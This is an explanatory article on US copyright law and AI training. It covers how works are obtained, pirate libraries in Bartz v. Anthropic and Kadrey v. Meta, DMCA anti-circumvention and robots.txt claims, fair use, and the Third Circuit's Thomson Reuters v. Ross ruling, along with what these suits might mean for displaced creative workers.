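# Copyright claims against AI training on creative and code work, and whether such suits could sustain displaced workers

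## What copyright protects and where AI developers copy

Copyright is the legal right to control the copying of a creative work. The author usually holds it first and can keep, sell or license it. Copying the work without permission is infringement unless a legal exception covers it, and the copyright's owner can sue. Generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, learn from enormous collections of existing text, pictures and code. Much of that material is under copyright, and developers copied a great deal of it without asking. Novelists, illustrators, record companies, newspapers and programmers have sued. Dozens of cases were pending in the United States when the U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), its study of AI training. In early November 2026, American courts still had not settled whether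 developers may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

Many of the people angriest about this copying have also lost work to AI. Whether copyright suits could support them depends on exactly what the law forbids, and is a separate question from whether developers broke the law.

### Expression and ideas

Section 102 of the US Copyright Act, *Subject matter of copyright*, protects original works of authorship "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". It lists eight categories, from literary works to buildings. Novels are literary works, illustrations are pictorial works, and courts treat computer code as literary too. The section excludes ideas, procedures, systems, methods of operation, concepts, principles and discoveries, however the author describes them. Facts are not protected either. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject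 Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example.

A novelist's copyright covers the wording of her book and the detailed working-out of its plot and characters, but anyone may write another novel about a detective who loses his memory. An illustrator's copyright covers the picture she drew but not the heavy outlines and muted greens by which clients recognise her, because courts treat style as an idea, which copyright does not protect. A programmer's copyright covers the text of his code file, but others may write their own code for the same sorting method. A machine that makes new pictures in the illustrator's style may therefore reduce her commissions without taking anything that her copyright protects.

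The threshold for originality is low enough that short summaries of points of law can meet it. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which state the points of law in a court's opinion. The opinions have no copyright, and the editors generally follow the court's own language and try to keep each note under 800 characters. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used thousands of these headnotes to train a rival search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the first US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the headnotes possess "a creative spark" and that Ross's use of them was not fair.

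Dave Hansen, writing for the Authors Alliance in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objects that the judges misapplied merger to the headnotes. That doctrine withholds protection when an idea can be expressed in so few ways that owning the words would amount to owning the idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule is an obvious candidate for merger. Ross has since asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Even if Hansen is right about headnotes, the objection does little for a developer who has copied whole novels or finished illustrations. It is stronger for code, where function often leaves the programmer few sensible ways to write a line.

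### What an owner controls and what a plaintiff must prove

*17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* (2002) gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works from it (such as a translation or abridgment) and distribute copies to the public. For most kinds of work, the owner also controls public performance and display. AI suits rely mainly on the reproduction right.

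Under the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist*, a plaintiff must first prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. An employer owns the copyright in what employees write on the job, as a work made for hire. *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, the law firm Jenner & Block's account of the trial ruling against Ross, divides copying into two findings. The defendant must have actually taken from the plaintiff's work rather than arrived at the same words independently, and the result must be substantially similar to the protected expression.

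The Ross evidence shows how a court can find copying. A contractor had written about 25,000 memos for Ross, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, and its drafters had often built the question from a headnote. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with both the memo questions and the underlying opinions. The comparison with the opinions mattered because a question that also resembled the opinion might only show that two people had read the same public document. For 2,243 headnotes, the judge found the question so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

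Neither element requires the owner to have lost a cent. Harm comes in later, through the size of any award and through the main defence, fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Judges must consider four statutory factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how substantial that part was;
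4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The defendant bears the burden of proof, and judges weigh the factors together instead of counting them. They also judge each use separately, because the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors, the judge analysed training models on books separately from storing pirated copies in a central library, according to EconoTimes in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Asking whether AI in general infringes is therefore less useful than examining each act of copying.

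### Five steps from a work to an output

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) divides the making of generative AI into eight stages, from the creation of works to the later adjustment of a finished system. It uses this much detail because different people make choices at different stages, and an early choice can change someone else's legal position at a later stage. Five steps are enough to follow a copy: obtaining works, storing and cleaning them, training, holding the weights, and producing outputs. The novel, the illustration and the code file pass through all five, though by different routes.

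A developer can license the novel from the publisher, buy a copy and scan it, or download it from a pirate library (a website or file collection that offers copyrighted books without permission). One such collection, Books3, held 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Books3 became part of the Pile, a public dataset that developers have used to train several language models. Developers often call such material "publicly available", which may mean only that it was on the internet.

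The illustration reaches developers less directly. LAION, an organisation that compiles image datasets, publishes lists of web addresses with captions, not the pictures. According to its own documentation, its staff downloaded the images, processed them and then discarded them. This contradicts one professor, who told the Copyright Office that because LAION publishes only lists, it had never downloaded an image file. Any developer who wants to train on the list has to download the pictures again. If the illustrator's drawing is on it, LAION made one copy and each developer who used that entry made another.

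The code file sits in a public repository under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change the code on stated conditions, often including credit to the programmer. The licence usually allows downloading, so any legal problem is more likely to arise later, when the code is used.

Storing and cleaning the data creates more copies. Engineers convert an e-book to plain text, remove duplicates and poor material, and merge what remains with other collections, writing new files as they go. LAION's team discarded about 90 per cent of a pool of 50 billion image-and-text pairs, including very small pictures and pictures that did not match their captions well. The Pile's builders included many documents from sources they valued, such as books, more than once. Deleting the dataset after training does not undo any of this copying, and major developers often keep their datasets for the next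 model.

Cleaning also removes text that is useless for training, such as "next" buttons and counts of likes. It sometimes removes the author's name and copyright notice too. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors, Meta told the court that it had removed copyright management information (CMI), along with other repetitive text, to improve performance. CMI includes the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms attached to a work, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) restricts its removal. The novel may lose a page at the front, but later users of the code file may rely on the notice at the top to learn who wrote it and on what terms they may use it.

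Engineers begin training by copying the dataset again, this time to faster storage, and then feed it to the model in batches. The model starts as a mathematical structure filled with random numbers, called weights. Given the opening words of a sentence in the novel, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program compares that prediction with the novelist's actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely. It repeats this for each following word, across a vast number of texts. A language model can learn from the code file in the same way. Many image models learn instead through diffusion, in which the program adds random noise to the illustration and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. After enough training, the model can start from pure noise and a caption and produce a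 new picture.

Lawyers can dispute whether the fragments passing through a computer's memory during this process count as copies. The legal test is whether they last for "more than transitory duration". Courts have found a copy where software stayed in memory long enough for a technician to use it, but not where a television stream stayed in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds. This question matters little here because the developer has already made many lasting copies.

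Whether a model's finished weights contain copies of its training data is disputed. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no such copy, and OpenAI described weights as large strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues in reply that the patterns a model learns can be abstract or highly specific, and that the most specific are the training text itself. The Copyright Office takes an intermediate position, that copying the weights infringes only if the model has memorised substantial protected expression, meaning that it retains the expression in a form from which it can be reproduced. The answer therefore varies by model and by work. Anyone who downloads such weights also makes a copy, which increases the number of possible defendants. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by visual artists,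 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims against a company that had taken no part in the training and had only downloaded and used the finished model. Users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in one month.

Copying can also occur at the last stage, when the model produces outputs. Most outputs match no particular source, but users have obtained near-exact film stills, recognisable cartoon characters and passages of news stories, and outputs like these probably infringe. For the three works, the outputs that risk infringement would be a page of the novel, a near-duplicate of the drawing, or a long stretch of the code without its licence. A bare statement of the novel's premise or a new picture in the illustrator's style would generally not be a copy.

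Some systems also fetch documents when answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes new copies, even of works the model never trained on, and news publishers are especially worried about it.

### The person copied and the person displaced

One artist, Bonnie Smith, told the Copyright Office that AI tools were "actively threatening my ability to get jobs in my field" and that all the art she had posted online to build her career could be stolen and used without her permission. She treats these as one injury, but the law treats them separately. Using her art without permission may infringe her copyright, but no one infringes copyright merely by taking another person's customers, even if that person loses earnings.

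A displaced worker, someone who has lost a job, commissions or earnings because AI does the work instead, may have no copyright claim. A copywriter has none, for example, if her employer owned everything she wrote. The Westlaw editors are, in a sense, in the same position, because they wrote the headnotes but Thomson Reuters owns the copyright and brought the suit. Conversely, a novelist whose book was in Books3 has had her work copied even if her sales didn't change.

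Even workers who own the copyright in their work may have no claim against the model that displaces them. Researchers at Cornell trained an image model, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, which their owners had granted in advance. They reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, a well-known commercial model, with a dataset less than 3 per cent of the size. If models like that can do an illustrator's job, she could lose it to one that never copied her work. Many working artists both own copyrights and risk displacement, but a claim has to begin with one of the acts of copying below.

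| Step | Does anyone make a copy? | Legal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining works | Yes | Unlawful acquisition, such as downloading from a pirate library or breaking access controls |
| Storing and cleaning | Yes, usually several | Keeping unlicensed copies; removing CMI |
| Training | Yes | Unlicensed copying, to which developers reply with fair use; harm to the market counts here |
| Holding the weights | Only if the model has memorised the work | The model itself as an infringing copy or derivative work |
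| Producing outputs | Only if the output reproduces protected expression | Infringing output; for code, also breach of an open-source licence |

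## Claims over how the works were obtained

The reproduction right covers a downloaded copy of a novel whether or not the developer ever trains a model on it. A developer can therefore win the argument over training and still owe the novelist for the download.

### The pirated and the purchased books in Bartz

*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collected books. In early 2021 a co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3. That June he took at least five million books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. It later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but kept the files. In 2024 it switched to print books, spending many millions of dollars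 on millions of them, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Anthropic argued that all this copying served a single use, training, which Judge William Alsup found to be fair. He disagreed that there was only one use, because under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol* the use depends on what the copier actually did with a work. Anthropic had trained on some of the books, but it had also built a permanent research library, planning to "store everything forever", and kept books there even after deciding never to train on them. The library needed its own justification, and for the seven million pirated copies Alsup found none except Anthropic's "pocketbook and convenience". Each pirated copy replaced one the company could have bought, and all four factors weighed against fair use.

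Alsup excused the scanned print books, although they sat in the same library. Anthropic had bought each paper copy and was entitled to keep it indefinitely. Scanning replaced that copy with a searchable file that took up less space. The paper original no longer existed, and Anthropic did not share the file outside the company. The authors objected that they might have charged more for a digital edition. Alsup assumed they could have, but held that copyright includes no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. Whether Anthropic's digital copy of a novel was lawful could therefore depend on whether it was scanned from a purchased book or downloaded from LibGen.

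Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies. He added that buying a book later would not cancel liability for pirating it, though it might reduce the damages. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. This was the largest copyright settlement in US history, according to *How Kadrey seeks to become Bartz II* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these suits.

### Whether a later fair use can excuse the download

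Anthropic's main objection was that if training is fair, the copying that makes training possible should be fair too. Earlier cases give this some support. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit excused a games company that had copied a rival's programs only to learn how to make compatible cartridges. The public never saw those copies. The Second Circuit also excused Google for copying entire library books to build a search tool. If every preparatory copy needed its own transformative purpose, projects like these would risk liability.

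Alsup answered that none of these copiers had started from a pirated copy. Accolade had bought its cartridges and copied them for one purpose. Google had worked from collections that libraries had lawfully assembled. In his reading, *Sega* removed an "artificial hurdle" for fair users but did not give them an "artificial head start". He also relied on a 1990s case against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their personal files. The courts held that the personal copies infringed, even though the company had paid for the originals and some copying for the laboratory might have been fair.

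Anthropic also pointed out that it could have borrowed the books from a library or bought them second-hand, paying the authors nothing. Alsup replied that it had done neither. That answer is legally sufficient, but Anthropic's point matters a good deal for anyone hoping that these claims will support authors.

The permanent library made the case easier to decide. Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file at once and then deleted it. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule, and the lawyer Barry Sookman lists the question as open in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025). Two days later, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled differently in *Kadrey v. Meta*, rejecting the plaintiffs' argument that Meta's copies from pirate libraries infringed separately from training.

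Neither ruling binds other judges. For a novel in print, Alsup's view seems more persuasive, since paying for the book would not have prevented the training. The objection is stronger where nobody sells or lends the work, a situation Alsup expressly distinguished.

### Downloads that also upload

Meta downloaded some of its books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file to one another while still receiving the rest. This exposed it to a further claim over uploading. In *Order Denying Meta's motion to dismiss*, Lee (2026) allowed a suit to go ahead from owners of adult films, who allege that Meta both downloaded and uploaded their work. Judge Lee explains that BitTorrent users who upload get faster downloads.

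Uploading matters because the copyright owner also controls distribution, and sending a file to a stranger does not help train a model. The Kadrey plaintiffs could therefore lose on training and still have a case. In the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026), Chhabria separated the claim that Meta itself distributed the books from the claim that it helped other BitTorrent users to infringe, which is contributory infringement. He thought the mechanics of torrenting might give Meta a defence to the distribution claim that would not work against the contributory one. The plaintiffs' lawyers had overlooked the contributory claim for over a year, and he criticised them at length for it. He "reluctantly" let them add it because authors who had never chosen these lawyers might otherwise lose their chance to bring it.

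The Supreme Court has since made contributory claims harder to prove. Under *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a plaintiff must show that the defendant affirmatively induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it. The legal news service MLex notes that Meta quickly pointed Chhabria to the ruling, but that the cases differ. Cox was an internet provider whose subscribers used BitTorrent, whereas Meta used BitTorrent itself.

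Meta replies to the distribution claim that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. Meta says that BitTorrent was the more efficient way to get the datasets, and the only way to get them in bulk from a pirate library called Anna's Archive. It also says that uploading is built into the system. Some publishers tried to test this argument by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had configured their own BitTorrent software. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused the request because an expert could examine the software that Meta used, but he ordered Meta to hand over records of the commands its staff had typed on the machines involved.

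The evidence so far makes the necessity argument look weak, at least for LibGen. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop uploading once a download had finished, though apparently not during the download. Meta has admitted that it took parts of LibGen by direct download and by BitTorrent, and that it uploaded some data, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's answer in Hobbs v. Meta admits downloading LibGen by direct download* (2026). Meta's own witness said that one engineer directly downloaded about seven million LibGen files in 2023, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026). If Meta could get millions of files without uploading anything, the uploading was a choice, even if BitTorrent was quicker.

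The dispute has grown since October 2026. On 19 October Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved the relevant downloads from pirate libraries, and to explain where it got nine terabytes of pirated material that it deleted in July 2023, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Later that month authors and publishers told the court that a former Meta researcher had admitted downloading and knowingly distributing Books3 through BitTorrent. Meta disputes his account, according to Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset, Deleted It*. Chhabria ruled that a class action by Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette and other publishers is related to the Kadrey case, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026).

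Judge Chhabria has not yet decided whether the uploading infringed. A hearing on motions that could end the claims is due on 25 February 2027. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026), the first trial is set to start on 3 May, in a separate suit by the magazine publisher Entrepreneur Media. If that company settles, another plaintiff will take the date.

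### Getting past technical barriers

Developers can collect most material on the web without a pirate library by using a crawler, a program that visits pages and copies them. Owners who object to this have turned to section 1201 of the DMCA, which forbids circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires information or a process authorised by the owner, such as a password or a decryption key, before anyone can reach the work. The violation is getting past the barrier, so the claim does not depend on what the developer does with the work afterwards.

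Many websites have only a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit but does not block them. Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable, argued that OpenAI had broken section 1201 by ignoring such files. On 15 December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, as MLex reported in *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025).

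Ziff Davis tried again, seeking to amend its complaint with more facts about industry practice, OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt files and changes to its crawler, GPTBot. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to allow the amendment. This seems right on the words of the statute, since a crawler's operator may understand a robots.txt file and still meet no barrier. Ziff Davis kept other claims, including one for removing CMI. But the law professor Eric Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, observes that a scraper could now cite the decision as grounds for treating robots.txt as legally irrelevant.

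YouTube is a harder case because anyone with a browser can watch most of its videos, but the site uses technical measures to prevent downloading. Yout, a service that saves YouTube streams as files, argues in a long-running dispute that a freely viewable video has no access control to circumvent. The record industry replies that a right to watch a stream is not a right to download it, as Van der Sar (2025) explains in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*. Whether YouTube's measures count as access controls matters because Section 1201 forbids bypassing an access control, but if a measure only restricts copying, it forbids dealing in tools to defeat the measure and not the act itself.

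Video makers have used this theory against several AI developers, with some success. Apple told a California court that the video makers suing it had relied on the wrong part of the DMCA, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit proceed on 9 October 2026, as MediaPost reported in *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). That month a judge also let a suit against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, proceed, finding it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. A New York judge then refused to dismiss a similar case against Runway, a maker of video-generating models, as Law360 reported in *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

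These are early rulings, in which a judge assumes the allegations are true. The theory also has critics outside the AI companies. Stoltz (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that researchers and journalists need automated tools to make sense of the open web. A rule that stops Apple's crawler could also stop those tools.

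### Website terms as a contract

A website can also forbid scraping in its terms of use and sue for breach of contract. Reddit did this in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had taken users' posts to train Claude. It brought five claims under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interference with its servers), interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. It made no copyright claim, and it would have struggled to make one over posts that its users wrote and own. Copyright claims are also "harder to prove", as the lawyer Vivek Jayaram said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*.

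Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's state claims were really copyright claims. Federal copyright law pre-empts, or overrides, state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and Stein had dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim for this reason. On 30 March 2026, however, Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's case back to state court because its allegations "go beyond merely copying", according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims*. The allegations concerned how Anthropic accessed the site, the strain on Reddit's servers, Reddit's privacy promises to users and false statements by Anthropic. Thompson did not rule on whether Reddit should win.

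### How developers can avoid these claims

Anthropic's change of method shows how quickly this source of money could disappear. In spring 2024 it wrote to major publishers about licensing books for training. Alsup thought it might have reached agreements, as another large technology company soon did with one publisher, but Anthropic let the talks lapse and bought print copies instead. He wrote that someone who buys a book owes "no further accounting for keeping the copy". The book's author earns an ordinary royalty on one sale if the copy is new and nothing if it is second-hand, however many models the company trains on it.

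Past downloads can still lead to large payments, and the suits against Meta may produce some. But each payment covers past conduct that the developer need not repeat. A novelist at least has a strong claim over a pirated copy of her book. When an illustrator posts a drawing on an open web page, a crawler usually has no barrier to break, and a programmer's open-source licence already allows the download.

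Streamed video and forum posts are harder to replace because they aren't sold second-hand. If the section 1201 and contract claims succeed, a developer may have to keep paying for access to them. That money may go to the platform rather than to the people who made the work. Mike Masnick points out in Techdirt's *dmca 1201* that Reddit already has a deal to supply Google with data, although its users own the copyright in their posts.

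## Whether training is excused: fair use and the European mining exception

On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys a novel and scans it is not liable for how it got the book. But it then copies the scan again to train a model, which the novelist never agreed to. Her claim over that copying depends in the United States on whether the training is fair use, and in the European Union on an exception for automated analysis, which she may be able to opt out of. The difference matters for payment because a developer whose training is fair use owes her nothing, however much the model earns.

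### How courts decide whether a use is transformative

Judges usually spend longest on the purpose of the copying, asking whether the use is transformative. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), where it asked whether the use added "something new, with a further purpose or different character" to the original. The case concerned the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". A parody has to borrow from its target to mock it, and the justices held that this one could be fair use even though the group sold it.

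Lower courts came to apply the test generously, and some thought a new meaning was enough to pass it. The Supreme Court narrowed the test in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a 1981 photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation charged the publisher Condé Nast $10,000 to put one of the portraits on a magazine cover, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the picture a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. The justices held, seven to two, that this did not make the magazine licence transformative. Goldsmith also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines, so in that use the two pictures served substantially the same purpose.

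Since *Warhol*, judges have treated a difference in purpose as a matter of degree and weighed it against the commercial character of the use. Copying for a purpose close to the original's requires some further justification. The justices contrasted the portrait in that case with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans, which commented on consumer culture by copying a label designed to sell soup.

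*Warhol* does not settle how broadly a judge should describe a purpose, which matters a great deal in AI cases. Suppose a developer trains an image model on our illustrator's book covers. A judge who describes the purposes narrowly will see a difference, because she drew the covers for people to look at and the developer copied them to adjust the model's parameters. A judge who describes them broadly will see a similarity, because she makes covers for publishers and the developer copied hers to build a model that does the same. Both descriptions are accurate, and most of the disagreement between the judges discussed below comes from which one they choose.

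The nature of the copied work matters less. Novels and illustrations are highly creative, which counts against the copier, while factual writing and functional code get weaker protection. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court excused Google for copying about 11,500 lines of the Java programming language's interface, partly because those lines were functional. Google had copied them so that programmers could use familiar commands when writing for Android phones. Our programmer therefore starts from a weaker position than the novelist.

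When courts consider the amount taken, copying a whole work usually counts against fair use, but not always. Google's book search tool needed complete scans so that it could search the full text of each book. The Second Circuit accepted this in 2015, partly because readers saw only snippets. AI developers make the same argument about training, in which a model learns from the whole text but its users see something else.

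### The training ruling in Bartz

On 23 June 2025 Alsup applied these factors to Claude. The plaintiffs were the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. They argued that the models trained on their books kept compressed copies of the books. Alsup assumed this was true and still ruled for Anthropic on training, which he called "exceedingly transformative".

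Alsup based his reasoning on a comparison with human readers. A person who wants to write reads other people's books, remembers passages, absorbs how they work and then writes something different. She pays for a book once, and the author cannot charge her again each time she recalls it or draws on it when she writes. Alsup thought that Anthropic's models had likewise trained on books "to turn a hard corner and create something different", and not to replace them. To the objection that the models had learned the authors' creative choices as well as bare facts, he replied that copyright does not protect methods, concepts or style.

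The US Copyright Office had rejected this comparison a month earlier. Its staff pointed out that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas a developer makes perfect copies and a model can process them almost instantly. In their view, training a large model on varied material will often be transformative, but how much so depends on what the developer does with the model. Training is most transformative when the system is used for research or for removing offensive posts, and least when it produces work for the same audience as the originals. This approach fits *Warhol* better than Alsup's analogy does, because it makes the actual use decisive. It also leaves judges with less certainty, because one general-purpose model may write marketing copy, debug software and imitate a thriller.

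Alsup's ruling also depended on what Claude's users had received. The authors did not allege that any output had infringed their books, and Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing text. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case, which the authors could bring if they ever had evidence. In effect, he allowed a model to hold copies of the books as long as users could not get them out, much as Google could hold complete scans behind a search tool that showed only snippets.

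Alsup counted the creative nature of the books against Anthropic, but not the amount copied. He accepted that a model of this kind needs an enormous quantity of text and that copying entire books was reasonable for that purpose. He also rejected the argument that Claude would produce a flood of competing books, a theory of market dilution that Chhabria took far more seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Anthropic settled over its pirated library before any appeals court could review the training ruling, so other judges may follow the ruling but are not bound by it.

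### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Four months before Alsup ruled, another judge rejected a fair use defence for a very different system, a legal search engine that Ross Intelligence had trained with Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross's request for a licence, and Ross then bought training memos from another company, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

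Ross's tool answered a lawyer's question, typed in ordinary language, with relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, none of them under copyright, and wrote no text of its own. To train it to identify relevant passages, the memo writers at LegalEase, Ross's contractor, graded the passages under each question as great, good, topical or irrelevant. Montgomery-Reeves notes that the passages graded great were most often those Westlaw had already linked to the headnote behind the question. Ross therefore got the Westlaw editors' judgement about which passage answered which point, as well as their wording.

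Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, had planned to leave most of the case to a jury. In August 2024 he postponed the trial because he had decided, on a closer reading, that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough" (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2025). On 11 February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. He saw no need for expert testimony on whether the memos resembled the headnotes, writing, "As a lawyer and judge, I am myself an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes" (quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit).

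Bibas held that the use was not transformative because Ross had copied the notes as an easier way to build a rival product, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). He also found harm to the market that extended well beyond lost Westlaw subscriptions. He wrote that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever used its own data to train search tools, since "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). That reasoning would help many other owners, such as novelists, who do not run rival chatbots but could sell licences.

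Ross had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, but it appealed. It called its use of the headnotes "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Its users never saw the headnotes. In a supporting brief, Authors Alliance (2025) argued that copying a work to extract its facts and ideas is highly transformative when the copier never reproduces the original as output. If the narrow description of purpose is right, Ross had about as strong a case for it as any developer could have, because its tool could not write new headnotes to compete with the originals.

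The Third Circuit chose the broad description. On 29 September 2026 its three judges affirmed Bibas's ruling, in an opinion that the court unsealed the next day. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's factor-by-factor review of the reasoning, reports that the judges accepted that training was an intermediate step and arguably a slight difference in use, but then considered its purpose. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a platform that does the same. This made the use "minimally transformative, at best".

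Ross relied on precedents that had helped developers elsewhere. The judges found Google's book search different because it served a different purpose from reading a book and could lead readers to buy one, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to cancel Westlaw. In the software cases, from *Sega* to *Google v. Oracle*, the copying had been necessary to reach functional elements that copyright does not protect and to make programs work together. Ross already had ten million free opinions from which its contractors could have written their own questions, and using the headnotes was merely quicker. The court held that "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," and Brinsa thinks developers should dwell on that line.

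The distinction between ease and necessity is not clear-cut, and the law professor Matthew Sag criticized it when Bibas drew it. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, observes that Google did not strictly need Java's commands either, since other smartphones worked without making things easy for Java programmers. He also objects that Bibas did not address comparable cases in which courts excused the copying, such as those on plagiarism detectors and the scanning of library books for text analysis. Still, Google was using something that Java programmers had already learned. Ross was saving itself some work, and it's hard to see why Thomson Reuters should have supplied that shortcut free to a competitor.

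The other factors gave Ross little help. The judges found that the nature of the headnotes, which are published and largely factual, slightly favoured Ross. Ross also pointed out that it had taken less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the judges answered that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had needed none of them. On market harm, they found that Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. This was easy to show because Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

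In a footnote, the judges noted that Ross had tried to access Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee had posed as a solo practitioner, and another had used a student account. The judges thought this conduct counted against Ross, insofar as good faith still matters to fair use. Authors Alliance had warned in its brief against treating a refused licence as evidence of bad faith. That is a fair point, since fair use exists partly for people whom owners turn down, but Ross had done more than go ahead after a refusal.

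### The building codes decision

Five months earlier, the same court had ruled the other way in *ASTM v. UpCodes*. ASTM writes technical standards, which governments sometimes adopt into building regulations. UpCodes runs a website where anyone can read the adopted versions for free, arranged by place and with local amendments. ASTM sued and asked for an immediate order to take its standards down. The trial judge refused because UpCodes was likely to win on fair use, and the Third Circuit affirmed on 7 April 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith explains.

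Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, based his oral argument on this decision. In the Third Circuit's transcript (2026), he opens by telling the judges that *UpCodes* requires them to "summarily reverse" the ruling against Ross. Ross did seem to have done less harm, because UpCodes showed complete standards to the public while Ross kept the headnotes inside its training process.

The two outcomes make sense if the reason for copying matters more than who sees the copy. Once a government has made a standard law, builders need its exact words because they have to obey them. Nobody has to obey a headnote, since the law is in the court's opinion, which Ross could copy freely and did. *UpCodes* was also a preliminary ruling about who would probably win, whereas Bibas had made a final decision on fair use for the 2,243 headnotes.

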